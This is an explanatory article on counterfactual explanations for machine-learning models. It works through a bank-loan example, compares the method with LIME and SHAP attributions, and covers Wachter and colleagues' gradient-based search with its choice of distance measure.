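# Counterfactual explanations for supervised and reinforcement learning

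## What a counterfactual explanation is

A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to be different about a case for a model to give another result. The standard example is a refused loan, where the explanation is that the bank would have approved the loan if the applicant's income had been £52,000. Such explanations belong to explainable AI, the part of computer science that tries to make the results of automated systems understandable to people. *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gave them their present form and proposed offering them to anyone affected by an automated decision. *Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning* (Verma, Dickerson and Hines, 2020) reviewed 39 papers with algorithms for producing them.

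Suppose the bank scores each application with this formula:

score = 0.05 × income − 0.10 × debt + 0.20 × years in job − 2

Income and debt are in thousands of pounds, and the bank approves any application that scores 0 or more. An applicant with an income of 30, a debt of 8 and one year in the job scores 1.5 − 0.8 + 0.2 − 2 = −1.1, so the bank refuses the application. Each extra £1,000 of income adds 0.05 to the score. Raising the score to 0 through income alone therefore takes another £22,000, which gives the figure of £52,000.

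Anyone can read this formula, which isn't true of much of the software that makes such decisions. Counterfactual explanations matter most for a black-box model, which returns an output for any input but has inner workings that are hidden or too complex to follow.

In this field, "counterfactual" can mean either the altered data point or the plain sentence that tells the person about the alteration. *A Novel Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithm for Counterfactual Generation* (2025) calls the first the counterfactual and the second the counterfactual explanation. The original case, called the instance, is written x, and the counterfactual is written x′. Here x is (30, 8, 1) and x′ is (52, 8, 1). An algorithm that finds x′, a point on the other side of the decision boundary from x, is called a generator. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the decision switches. In the loan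 model, it consists of every combination of income, debt and years that scores exactly 0.

### The machine learning terms

Income, debt and years in the job are features, the recorded properties of a case that a model takes as input. A classifier is a model that sorts cases into classes, here "approve" and "refuse". In practice, a learning algorithm sets weights such as 0.05 and 0.20 from past cases. This is called training, and when the past cases include the right answers, it is called supervised learning.

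Counterfactual explanations are post-hoc, meaning that the generator works after training and only tries inputs on the finished model. They are also local, because each one explains a single decision about a single case, whereas a global explanation covers the model's behavior across all cases.

Researchers have also applied counterfactual explanations to clustering and reinforcement learning. Clustering groups similar cases without any right answers to learn from. A bank might group its customers by spending habits and only afterwards ask what each group has in common. Reinforcement learning trains an agent, a system that acts over time. At each step, the agent is in some state, meaning its situation at that moment. It takes an action and receives a reward, a number that is higher when things go well. Training adjusts the agent's policy, the rule by which it chooses an action in each state,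 to maximize the total reward. For a driving agent, the state might be the positions and speeds of nearby cars, and the action might be to brake. Gajcin and Dusparic (2022), in *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, found extensive work on counterfactuals for supervised models but few methods for agents.

### The definition and where it came from

Wachter and colleagues defined a counterfactual explanation as a statement of this form: the model returned score p because certain variables had the values v₁, v₂ and so on; if those variables had been v₁′, v₂′ and so on, with everything else the same, the model would have returned p′. In their example, the applicant earns £30,000 and would have needed to earn £45,000 to get the loan. For the loan model above, p is −1.1, p′ is 0, and only income changes.

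Many altered cases fit the template, such as an income of 60 or one of 600. Wachter and colleagues therefore added that an ideal counterfactual changes the values as little as possible, and called it the "closest possible world" in which the result is different.

That phrase comes from philosophy. Philosophers have long disputed what makes a sentence of the form "if A had been so, C would have been so" true. The most popular answer, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019), goes back to David Lewis and Robert Stalnaker. It uses possible worlds, which are ways things might have been. The sentence is true if, among the worlds where A holds, C holds in all those closest to the actual world. Lewis took "closest" to mean most similar.

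Adding a condition to the "if" part of a counterfactual can therefore make a true sentence false. In the loan model, the applicant would have got the loan if their income had been 52. If their income had been 52 and their debt 30, the score would have been −2.2 and the bank would have refused. The first counterfactual is still true because the debt stays at 8 in the closest case with an income of 52.

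Lewis asks what would have followed from a given "if", whereas a generator starts with the approval and looks for the nearest "if" that leads to it. Finding the nearest one requires a numerical distance between x and x′, but which similarities matter depends on the context, and philosophers have never agreed on a measure. Wachter and colleagues did not claim to have one either, but suggested a first choice of distance and left its refinement to people who know the particular use.

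The nearest ancestor of counterfactual explanations within machine learning is a method for text, which Martens and Provost proposed in *Explaining Data-Driven Document Classifications* (2014). They considered advertisers who want to keep their advertisements off objectionable web pages. A classifier can flag these pages, but it uses tens of thousands of words or more as features, and a list of that many weights does not explain to the owner of a blocked page why it was blocked. Martens and Provost instead explain the classification with a short set of words, chosen so that deleting all of them from the page changes its class but deleting only some of them does not.

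For one page in their study, the set was "welcome", "fiction", "erotic", "enter", "bdsm" and "adult". Without these six words, the classifier no longer labels the page as adult content. Adult sites often greet visitors with a notice asking them to confirm their age, which would explain why "welcome" is in the set. The sets often contained about a dozen words.

Wachter and colleagues called this the machine learning work most closely related to theirs. They also pointed out that it can only remove words and does not extend easily to continuous quantities such as income.

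### Three aims, and a closed box

Wachter and colleagues, writing about European data protection law, gave three reasons a person would want an explanation of a decision made about them. These reasons don't depend on what the law requires.

The person may want to understand the decision. The refused applicant learns that the result depended partly on income, and how far short their income fell.

The person may also want to contest the decision. If the applicant really earns £53,000 and the bank's record of £30,000 is a typing error, the counterfactual shows which entry to dispute. Without it, the applicant might have to check everything the bank holds. A counterfactual can also expose a worse fault. If the altered case differs from the original in the applicant's race, the decision depended on race. But a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not show that the model ignores race,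 because it reveals only some of the facts on which the decision depends.

The third aim is to get a different decision in future. An applicant who expects a pay rise can work out whether to apply again. This use needs the most added assumptions. The bank must still be using the same model, or have promised to honour the old figure, and the pay rise must not harm the application in some other way, as it might if it came with a change of career. A counterfactual explanation shows only which profile would have brought the loan. *A survey of algorithmic recourse* (Karimi, Barthe and colleagues, 2020) therefore treats which actions would have produced that profile as a separate question.

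Wachter and colleagues argued that none of these aims requires describing the inside of the model. Even a small neural network they trained for their tests, with two hidden layers of 20 units each, had 941 weights, and the large networks of the time had more than ten million parameters. Listing these would not help an applicant. A counterfactual gives only the link between some facts outside the model and the result, so the lender also keeps its trade secrets and exposes no other customer's data.

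Finding a counterfactual can require more access to the model than checking one. To check that an income of 52 would change the decision, it is enough to run the model on the altered application. Some generators also find counterfactuals by trying inputs and looking at outputs, which Verma and colleagues count among the attractions of the approach. But Karimi and colleagues list Wachter's own search among the methods that need gradients, which describe how the output shifts as each input shifts slightly. Whoever runs that search therefore needs more than the model's decisions, though the applicant does not need to see inside the model.

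Wachter and colleagues also acknowledge that a few counterfactuals are not enough to explain how a system works as a whole, and that assessing a charge of systematic bias requires statistics over many decisions.

### A statement about the model

The statement "An income of £52,000 would have brought approval" describes the bank's formula. It gives no information about whether a better-paid applicant would have repaid the loan. Martens and Provost had already distinguished between explaining how the world works and explaining how the model works.

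Wachter and colleagues illustrated this with an analogy to belief. A person might trust a stranger only because the stranger is a Capricorn. The statement "If the stranger were not a Capricorn, this person would not trust them" is then true and correctly explains the trust, even though star signs have nothing to do with honesty. Similarly, if a model learned an equally meaningless pattern from its training data, the resulting counterfactuals would be just as true.

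A model computes its prediction from the features, so the prediction is always an effect of them. *Deep Backtracking Counterfactuals for Causally Compliant Explanations* (2023) stresses that the real-world outcome may instead cause a feature, or share a cause with it. For example, a borrower's debt can grow because they have trouble with repayments. In the loan model, reducing the debt figure raises the score regardless of how the debt arose.

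This narrowness makes counterfactuals reliable in one way. Some other methods explain a model by fitting a simpler model to it, and the simpler model may be wrong. Counterfactuals come from the model's actual outputs, so *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes them as always truthful about the model.

### How to judge a counterfactual

Many altered cases fit the template, so researchers compare them on a few criteria. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (Stefanowski, 2026) lists validity, proximity, sparsity, actionability and plausibility as the most common, and many authors add diversity. Six changes to the refused application show why these criteria matter. The table's last column adds up the sizes of the changes, in thousands of pounds and in years.

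| Change to the application | New score | Features changed | Sum of changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income 45 | −0.35 | 1 | 15 |
| Income 52 | 0 | 1 | 22 |
| Income 80 | 1.4 | 1 | 50 |
| Income 40 and debt 2 | 0 | 2 | 16 |
| Debt −3 | 0 | 1 | 11 |
| 6.5 years in job | 0 | 1 | 5.5 |

A counterfactual is valid if the model gives the desired result for it. The income of 45 from Wachter's illustration fails this test, so it would mislead this applicant. For a group, *Fair Recourse for All* (2026) measures validity as the share of people for whom the generator found a change that works.

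Proximity is how close the counterfactual is to the instance under a chosen distance. An income of 52 is closer than one of 80, so it is a better target to give the applicant. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) uses a common distance, the plain sum in the last column. By that measure, the closest valid counterfactual is to have spent 6.5 years in the job. But the sum treats one year as equal to £1,000, and if the bank had recorded income in pounds, the 22 would have been 22,000. It is therefore sensible to put the features on a common scale before computing the distance.

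Sparsity is how few features the counterfactual changes. Raising income to 52 changes one feature, while raising it to 40 and paying the debt down to 2 changes two, even though the total change is smaller (16 against 22). Proximity and sparsity can therefore favour different counterfactuals. The usual argument for sparsity is that people follow shorter explanations more easily.

A counterfactual is plausible if it resembles cases that occur in the data. A debt of −3 gives a score of exactly 0, but it is implausible because no applicant has owed minus £3,000. Less obviously, a counterfactual can be implausible because it combines values that are each ordinary but never occur together, such as 40 years in the job and a school-leaver's wage.

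A counterfactual explanation is actionable if the person could make the changes it describes. The applicant can pay off debt, but would have to wait 5.5 years to reach 6.5 years in the job. If the model had also used age, the applicant could not have followed advice to be ten years younger.

Diversity usually means that the generator offers several distinct counterfactuals. The applicant might receive both the income of 52 and the combination of 40 and 2, and choose between them. *ACE* (2025) cites this wider choice as the reason for wanting diversity. However, *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* uses the term for how varied the changed features are within one counterfactual, so two papers that report "diversity" may be measuring different things.

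No generator performs best on every measure. Stefanowski observes that designers build their methods to satisfy particular measures, and that papers introducing a new method generally show it outperforming others on selected ones. Even very similar methods can return quite different counterfactuals for the same case.

Some of the conflicts are logical, so better engineering will not remove them. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (Amgoud and Cooper, 2026) proves that certain combinations of desirable properties are impossible for classifiers whose features take finitely many values. For example, no generator can, for every classifier and every instance, return an explanation that contains only new values and guarantees a different result for any case with those values. The usual kind of counterfactual only has to change the result for the one altered case. An income of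 52, for instance, changes the result for an applicant who owes £8,000 but not for one who owes £30,000.

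## How counterfactuals differ from feature attributions

The main alternative to a counterfactual is a feature attribution, which gives each feature a number for its contribution to one output of the model. According to *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (Cheon, Friedler and Ustun, 2024), lenders in the United States commonly explain a refusal by ranking the features on these numbers and listing the top few in a letter to the applicant. The two best-known attribution methods are LIME and SHAP. Like counterfactuals, they are post-hoc and local, and can treat the model as a black box.

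### What LIME and SHAP compute

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) proposed LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which approximates a complicated model with a simple one in the neighbourhood of a single case. LIME first splits the case into parts that a person would recognise, such as the words in a message or the patches of an image. It then makes many altered copies by removing parts at random, and runs the model on each copy. Copies closer to the original count for more, with a copy at distance D getting the weight exp(−D²/σ²), where σ sets how fast the weight falls. Finally, LIME fits a linear formula to the model's outputs on the weighted copies, keeping only a few parts, and presents the formula's coefficients as the explanation.

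The bank's model is already linear, so LIME has little to approximate. If LIME varies income, debt and years directly, a plain linear fit recovers the weights 0.05, −0.10 and 0.20. If a model curves sharply even close to the case, no linear approximation fits well there, though Ribeiro and colleagues point out that the user can measure the misfit on the sampled copies.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) on Shapley values, a rule from game theory for sharing a team's winnings among its players. Here the players are the features. The amount to share is the gap between the model's output for this case and its average output over a reference population, often the training data. The calculation starts with no features known, so the expected output is the average. It then reveals the features one at a time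 and records how far each one moves the expected output. A feature's effect can depend on which others are already known, so SHAP averages over every possible order. The value for feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

where n is the number of features, the sum runs over every set S of the other features, and v(S) is the expected output when only the features in S are known. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i.

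Lundberg and Lee showed that only Shapley values have three properties together. The values and the average output add up to the model's output (local accuracy). A feature that is missing from the case gets zero (missingness). If the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other features are, its value does not fall (consistency). *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) restates the definitions and proves the result formally. The exact calculation covers every subset of features, and the number of subsets doubles with each added feature, so for larger models the software estimates the values by sampling.

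### The refused application again

Suppose the bank's average applicant has an income of 45, a debt of 6 and six years in the job. That person scores 0.85. For a linear model whose features vary independently, the order of revealing them doesn't matter, and the SHAP value of a feature is its weight times the difference between its value and the average. For income, this is 0.05 × (30 − 45) = −0.75.

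| Feature | Applicant | Average | SHAP value | Score if moved to the average | Value that alone brings approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 30 | 45 | −0.75 | −0.35 | 52 |
| Debt | 8 | 6 | −0.20 | −0.9 | none |
| Years in job | 1 | 6 | −1.00 | −0.1 | 6.5 |

The three values sum to −1.95, the gap between 0.85 and the applicant's −1.1. Years in the job ranks first, yet raising it to six and changing nothing else would bring the score only to −0.1, and the bank would still refuse. Debt also has a negative value, but paying it all off would bring the score only to −0.3.

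The SHAP values correctly measure the applicant's distance from the average, but the refusal depends on the distance from the decision boundary. The SHAP values also change with the reference population. If the reference applicants average two years in the job, the value for years shrinks to −0.20 and income ranks first. The counterfactual income of 52 stays the same, because it depends only on the applicant and the model.

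SHAP therefore also makes a comparison, between this applicant and a population. It explains why this applicant scores 1.95 less than average, and for that purpose it has the advantage of covering all the features at once, in amounts that add up to the difference. A single counterfactual shows only one of many possible changes that would have brought approval. Someone who knew only that an income of 52 would have been enough would not learn that the short time in the job lowered the score more than the low income did, or that debt affected the score at all.

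A full list of feature contributions is especially useful to someone looking for faults in a model. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell messages about Christianity from messages about atheism, and it was right on 94% of the test messages. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host" from the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. Despite its high test accuracy, the classifier would have failed on messages from anywhere else.

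### Moving the score without moving the decision

An applicant who wants to know what would change the decision needs a counterfactual explanation rather than a feature attribution. Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020) compared SHAP with counterfactuals on this task in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*. They define a counterfactual explanation as a set of features such that replacing all of them with reference values, such as averages, changes the decision, but replacing only some of them does not. This extends an earlier method by Martens and Provost, which deleted words from web pages. The refused application has two such sets, one of years and income, the other of years and debt. The income of 52 does not appear because the definition allows only the average income of 45 as a replacement. This restriction keeps the comparison fair, since SHAP uses averages too, but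 it excludes ways to change the decision that an unrestricted search would find.

Their small example shows that a feature can contribute most to the score without affecting the decision. Three features, A₁, A₂ and A₃, are each 0 or 1. The score is A₁ + A₂ + 10A₁A₃ + 10A₂A₃, and the decision is yes when the score is at least 1. When all three features are 1, the score is 22 and the SHAP values are 6, 6 and 10. A₃ ranks highest, but it can never affect the decision. If A₁ or A₂ is 1, the score is at least 1 without A₃, and if both are 0, A₃ adds nothing.

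Running SHAP on the decision itself, coded as 0 or 1, fixes only part of the problem. In the example, the values become 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so A₃ correctly gets no credit. But a system with the score A₁ × A₂ gets the same three values, even though removing either A₁ or A₂ is enough to change its answer to no, while the original system's answer changes only if both are removed. SHAP also fails to show which changes would reverse the loan refusal. With averages as the reference, it assigns two thirds to years and one sixth each to income and debt. Income and debt look equally important, although a large enough rise in income would bring approval and no reduction in debt would.

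Fernández-Loría and colleagues then ran three case studies on real data, applying SHAP to the decision itself in the first two. The first used 71,938 loans from the lending platform Lending Club. A logistic regression (a linear formula whose result is converted into a probability) estimated each borrower's chance of default, and a simulated lender refused anyone above 23%. SHAP ranked the loan amount as the most important feature for two of the refused applicants. Yet one had six counterfactual explanations and the other fifteen, and they shared only one, that the loan was too large.

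The researchers then allowed only the second applicant's loan amount and income to change. SHAP gave each a weight of 0.5, and moving either one to its average would have been enough for approval. When they made the lender stricter by 2.5 percentage points, the applicant needed both changes, but the SHAP weights stayed at 0.5 each.

The second study used the Facebook Likes of 587,745 people, with 10,822 pages as features, to simulate an advertiser targeting people over 50. The system wrongly targeted a 34-year-old. Five runs of SHAP on this decision gave five different lists of the three most important pages, and only Paul McCartney's page was on all of them. The search for counterfactuals took a tenth of a second, and one of the counterfactuals it found was that the person would not have been targeted without the Like for Paul McCartney. The differences between the SHAP lists are evidence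 about sampling rather than about Shapley values as such, because the top three pages became stable with eight times as many samples, though each run then took 21 seconds instead of 3.

The third study concerned a charity's mailing list. One model predicted the chance that a household would donate, and another predicted the amount. The system multiplied the two predictions and selected the 5% of households with the highest results to receive a letter. The researchers computed SHAP values for each model separately. For one selected household, the average size of past gifts had a negative SHAP value in the amount model, as if it had counted against selection. Yet it appeared in all six counterfactual explanations for why the charity wrote to that household.

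The decision systems in these studies are simulations, and Provost helped originate the counterfactual approach. But the example of the stricter lender holds regardless of anyone's preferences, because two systems can have the same weights and still require different things of an applicant.

The studies also show that counterfactuals share a weakness with SHAP, since both depend on the values used to replace a borrower's actual ones. When the researchers used values typical of similar approved borrowers instead of plain averages, the loan amount disappeared from the explanations and low income became the main reason. Critics also object that one decision can have a great many counterfactuals but only one set of Shapley values. Fernández-Loría and colleagues reply that a search can rank the counterfactuals by relevance and show only the best.

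### Testing whether the top features are necessary or sufficient

*Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) turns the comparison into a test that works on any attribution. A feature's value is necessary for a result if changing that feature alone can change the result, and sufficient if the result stays the same however the other features change. In the loan model, the income of 30 is necessary for the refusal, because raising it to 52 would reverse the decision. The single year in the job is also necessary, but the debt of 8 is not. None of the three values is sufficient, because with any one of them fixed, changing the others can still lead to approval.

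To measure a feature's necessity, the researchers let a counterfactual generator change only that feature and counted how many of the requested counterfactuals it found. To measure sufficiency, they froze the feature, let the generator change everything else, and recorded how far its success rate fell. They tested the three features that LIME and SHAP ranked highest, on 200 cases from each of the Adult-Income, German-Credit and LendingClub datasets. The generators were Wachter's method and DiCE, which looks for several varied counterfactuals at once.

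On German-Credit, which has 20 features, no top-three feature reached a necessity of 50%, and many stayed below 30%. Changing the other 17 features together produced nearly all the counterfactuals requested. Sufficiency was close to zero on both German-Credit and Adult-Income because the generators almost always produced counterfactuals even with a top feature held fixed. LendingClub was different because one feature, the grade the company gives each loan, dominates the dataset. LIME ranked the grade first in 98% of cases and SHAP in 73%. Changing LIME's top feature was almost always enough to produce one counterfactual, but its sufficiency, measured with DiCE, was still below 20%.

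The experiment's design partly explains this result. On German-Credit, the generator could change only one feature in one condition but 17 in the other. Freezing one of the 20 features also leaves 19 others to change, however important the frozen one is. Higher-ranked features still generally had higher necessity, but the results rule out a common reading of "most important feature" as the one that has to change.

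Mothilal and colleagues also derived feature attributions from counterfactuals, scoring each feature by how often the generator changed it. On German-Credit, the scores from DiCE's counterfactuals agreed little with those from LIME or SHAP, with correlations below 0.25. The features that LIME ranked 13th and 18th on average were DiCE's top two in 98% of cases. For a model predicting hospital admission from more than 200 features, DiCE ranked triage measurements first, LIME the patient's main complaint, and SHAP demographic features. The researchers recommend using both kinds of explanation because neither is complete on its own.

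### Two impossibility results

Experiments like these don't show whether a better attribution method would solve the problem, but two theorems limit what any such method can do.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) studies methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its values sum to the difference between the model's output for the case and the average output over the reference population. It is linear if, when the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature gets the value it would get if its own function were the whole model. SHAP and Integrated Gradients, another widely used method, have both properties.

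The difficulty appears even with one feature. Suppose an applicant has an income of £30,000 and is compared with a single reference person who has an income of £45,000. Completeness requires the attribution for income to equal the applicant's score minus the reference person's score. In model A, the score rises steadily by 0.05 for every extra £1,000, so the attribution is −0.75. In model B, the score falls by 0.25 between £30,000 and £35,000 and then rises by 1.0 between £35,000 and £45,000, so the attribution is also −0.75. A pay rise of £3,000 would raise the applicant's score under model A and lower it under model B, even though the attribution is the same in both.

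The theorem generalises this. It assumes that the feature varies continuously around the case, that part of the reference population lies outside the neighbourhood of interest, and that the possible models can vary freely outside that neighbourhood, as neural networks can. Then, for any attribution value and any two local behaviours, such as "rises with income" and "falls with income", one possible model has the first behaviour, another has the second, and both have that attribution value. Someone who sees only the attribution cannot be sure of identifying the model's behaviour more reliably than by tossing a coin.

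This is a worst-case result, and it might not apply to models produced by real training. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained neural networks on five tabular and three image datasets, and used the attributions to guess whether raising a feature would raise the output. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. LIME and plain gradients, which the theorem does not cover, sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was near chance on images.

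This does not apply to linear models, so an applicant who knew that the bank's model was linear could safely work out from the SHAP values which way to change each feature. For other models, the researchers recommend running the model on many altered inputs and observing the results, which is also how some generators find counterfactuals. This can take a lot of computation. By their calculation, checking whether a model responds to any of ten features takes roughly 20,000 runs for a detection rate above 90%.

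*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a separate impossibility result for very simple functions with one group of correlated features. It proposes attributing the output to groups of features instead of individual features.

The other theorem applies to counterfactuals as well. Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022), in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, prove that for some continuous models, no method that gives each person a direction in which to change can both provide recourse and be robust. A method provides recourse if, whenever a person can reach a satisfactory result within some maximum distance, the direction leads to one. It is robust if a small change in the person's features changes the explanation only slightly. The theorem assumes only that a person's satisfaction depends solely on the model's outputs, that some people are not satisfied with their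 current features but could be with others, and that the features can vary by more than the maximum distance.

For example, suppose a grant scheme accepts people with incomes of up to 20 or of at least 60, and applicants can change their income by at most 25. Someone at 30 can qualify only by lowering their income, so the direction must be negative, while someone at 50 can qualify only by raising it, so the direction must be positive. Between 35 and 45, either change would work. If the direction changes smoothly from negative to positive, it must be zero somewhere in that range, and a person at that point gets no advice even though they could have qualified.

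The nearest counterfactual always provides recourse when any exists, so when recourse and robustness conflict, it is not robust. In the grant scheme, the nearest counterfactual jumps from 20 to 60 as a person's income passes 40, so two people with almost the same income get opposite advice. Fokkema and colleagues think recourse should take priority. They suggest returning all the directions that work, because this set can change more gradually than a single direction. The conflict also disappears if the set of accepted cases is convex, meaning that any mixture of two accepted cases is accepted too. The loan model has this property, so its nearest counterfactuals shift smoothly from one applicant to the next.

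### How often the listed reasons could not help

US law requires lenders to give the principal reasons for refusing credit, and official guidance recommends listing up to four. Cheon and colleagues measured how often such a list contains a feature that the applicant could have changed to get approved. Their responsiveness score for a feature is the share of permitted changes to it that lead to approval. Other features stay fixed unless the change unavoidably affects them. The permitted changes exclude impossible ones, such as growing younger.

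Suppose that within five years the refused applicant could reach any whole-number income from 31 to 60, any debt from 0 to 7, or between two and six years in the job. Nine of the 30 possible incomes, those from 52 upwards, bring approval, so income scores 0.3. None of the possible values for debt or years in the job brings approval, so both features score 0, even though years in the job has the largest SHAP value.

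The researchers trained models on three public credit datasets and listed the top four features for each applicant the models refused. The table gives the results for logistic regression. Some applicants had no way to get approved, or needed to change several features together, so no list of single features could have helped them. The second column gives their share, which is the lowest failure rate any method could achieve.

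| Dataset | Refused applicants with no single-feature route | LIME lists with no useful feature | SHAP lists with no useful feature | SHAP lists limited to changeable features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELOC (home equity loans) | 59.0% | 92.7% | 77.3% | 70.3% |
| German credit | 25.8% | 91.7% | 100.0% | 65.1% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 27.6% | 65.5% | 46.8% | 33.1% |

Many of SHAP's failures on HELOC were therefore unavoidable. Its failures on German credit are harder to excuse, because about three quarters of the refused applicants could have succeeded by changing one feature, yet no SHAP list included a feature that would have worked. Removing unchangeable features from the lists helped, but large gaps remained on HELOC and German credit. The constraints covered only indisputable limits, so the true rates of useful advice are probably lower.

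Telling an applicant which feature is responsive may not be enough without a target value. In the Give Me Some Credit dataset, Cheon and colleagues found an applicant who was using 99% of their available credit. A more complex model would have approved them at 66% but not at 55%. For another applicant, with a monthly income of 4,100, the only income change that would have secured the loan was a drop of at least 581. A letter that listed "income" as a reason would have led that applicant to try to raise it. A counterfactual would have correctly given a lower income at which the model would approve the loan, but that is useless as advice.

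## Searching with gradients: Wachter's method and DiCE

The loan model is simple enough to explain by hand, because each extra £1,000 of income always adds the same amount to the score. A neural network has no such fixed rate, and with 20 features there are far too many altered applications to try them all. Wachter and colleagues therefore adapted the procedure that trains such models, which adjusts the weights until the outputs match the known answers. Their search keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the case until the model gives the desired output.

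### The objective

The search solves

min over x′, max over λ:  λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here f(x′) is the model's output for the altered case, y′ is the desired output, and d is a distance. The squared term penalizes missing the desired output, and the distance term penalizes moving away from the original case. The weight λ (lambda) sets how much the squared term counts.

Maximising over λ turns the penalty into a strict requirement. If x′ misses the target at all, its total grows without limit as λ increases, so x′ cannot be the minimum. This leaves only cases with f(x′) = y′, where the penalty is zero and the total is just the distance. The solution is therefore the closest case with exactly the desired output.

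A computer cannot use an infinite λ, so the program starts with a modest value, finds the best x′, and checks whether the output is close enough to y′. If not, it raises λ and searches again. The table shows the results for the refused applicant when y′ is 0 and each £10,000 of income counts as one unit of distance.

| λ | Income found | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | −1 |
| 10 | 50 | −0.1 |
| 100 | 51.8 | −0.01 |
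| 1,000 | 51.98 | −0.001 |

In this example the score always falls short by 1/λ, so the bank would still refuse an applicant who earned £51,980. To produce a valid counterfactual, the program has to target a score slightly above the boundary. *Counterfactual Explanations (CEs)*, a set of lecture slides from LMU Munich, lists choosing λ by trial and error as a weakness of the method, since no principle fixes its value in advance.

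For each λ, the program searches by gradient descent. It computes how the objective would change if each feature shifted slightly, takes a small step in the direction that lowers the objective, and repeats. Wachter and colleagues used Adam, a standard training algorithm that adapts the size of its steps, but found that any algorithm that could train the model seemed to work equally well.

Small downhill steps can end in a local minimum, a point that is better than everything near it but not the best overall. Suppose a smooth score is positive for incomes below 20 or above 60 and negative in between. For an applicant with an income of 45, the nearest counterfactual is at 60, but a search that starts at 10 will settle near 20. Wachter and colleagues therefore ran the search from several random starting points and kept the best result. They suggested that the other results could serve as a varied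 set of alternatives. The loan model needs no restarts, because its objective has only one minimum.

Implementations can differ from the original method in these details. Seldon's *CF*, the documentation for one implementation, describes a version that puts λ on the distance term, so a smaller λ gives relatively more weight to reaching the target. The program tries values from 10⁻¹ down to 10⁻¹⁰ to find a range in which counterfactuals exist, then repeatedly halves that range to find the largest λ that still works. It always starts from the original case, so it lacks the protection of random restarts.

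### Why the distance matters

Under the plain sum of changes, the closest valid counterfactual for the refused applicant was 6.5 years in the job, because the sum counted one year the same as £1,000. Wachter and colleagues put the features on a common scale by dividing each change by the feature's median absolute deviation (MAD):

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

The MAD is the median distance from the median. For incomes of 25, 35, 45, 55 and 65, the median is 45, the distances from it are 20, 10, 0, 10 and 20, and the MAD is 10. If the top earner had an income of 650 instead of 65, the MAD would still be 10, while the standard deviation would be about 17 times as large. A few extreme cases therefore have little influence on the scale.

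Suppose the MADs among the bank's applicants are 10 for income, 4 for debt and 2 for years in the job.

| Feature | Score gained per MAD of change | Change needed if nothing else changes | Distance in MADs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.5 | +22 | 2.2 |
| Debt | 0.4 | −11 (impossible) | 2.75 |
| Years in job | 0.4 | +5.5 | 2.75 |

The closest counterfactual is now an income of 52. A sum of absolute changes, scaled or not, is an L1 distance. Here each MAD of change adds the same amount to the distance, whichever feature changes, so the smallest change that gains 1.1 points uses only the feature that gains the most points per MAD. Changing both features would gain some of the points at the lower rate of 0.4 per MAD.

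Squaring each scaled change before adding changes the closest counterfactual, which now raises income by 9.65, lowers debt by 3.09 and adds 1.54 years in the job. The first tenth of a MAD adds only 0.01 to the squared distance, but going from 2.1 to 2.2 MADs adds 0.43. Several moderate changes therefore give a smaller distance than one large change. The spread-out change has a squared distance of 2.12, compared with 4.84 for raising income alone. Under L1, raising income alone is closer, at 2.2 compared with 2.51 for the spread-out change.

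For a linear model, *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples* (2021) gives a formula for the smallest change under the squared distance, −f(x)w/‖w‖², where w is the list of weights and ‖w‖² is the sum of their squares. Measured per MAD, the loan model's weights are 0.5, −0.4 and 0.4, and their squares sum to 0.57. Multiplying each weight by 1.1/0.57 gives changes of 0.965, −0.772 and 0.772 MADs, which are the three changes above.

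This formula comes from research on adversarial examples, which are slightly altered inputs, usually images, that make a classifier give a wrong answer. Wachter and colleagues describe these as counterfactuals under another name. Most methods from that research make tiny changes to many features, which works well for fooling a classifier but badly for explaining one.

L1 gives shorter explanations, but its choice of feature can depend on a narrow margin. If the MAD of income were 7 instead of 10, the extra £22,000 would count as 3.14 MADs, and the closest counterfactual would again be 6.5 years in the job. Only the spread of other people's incomes would have changed, and that spread is a poor guide to how hard this applicant would find it to earn more.

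### The law-school experiment

Wachter and colleagues compared these distances on their small neural network with 941 weights. It predicted law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade-point average (GPA), entrance exam score (LSAT) and race, coded as 0 for white and 1 for black. Other researchers had used this data to study fairness, because models trained on it become biased against black students. For each of five students, Wachter's team searched for the changes that would bring the predicted grade to 0, the average.

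The table shows the counterfactuals for two students with below-average predictions. Each entry lists GPA, LSAT and race in that order.

| Distance | Values allowed for race | Black student (3.3, 28.0, 1) | White student (2.7, 18.3, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared, unscaled | any number | 3.5, 28.1, −0.3 | 2.9, 18.4, −1.0 |
| Squared, unscaled | 0 or 1 | 5.3, 28.9, 0 | 8.4, 20.6, 0 |
| Squared, scaled by standard deviation | any number | 3.5, 39.8, 0.4 | 2.8, 28.1, −0.4 |
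| Squared, scaled by standard deviation | 0 or 1 | 3.4, 33.4, 0 | 2.9, 34.1, 0 |
| L1, scaled by MAD | any number | 3.3, 34.4, 0.1 | 2.7, 35.8, 0.1 |
| L1, scaled by MAD | 0 or 1 | 3.3, 33.5, 0 | 2.7, 34.9, 0 |

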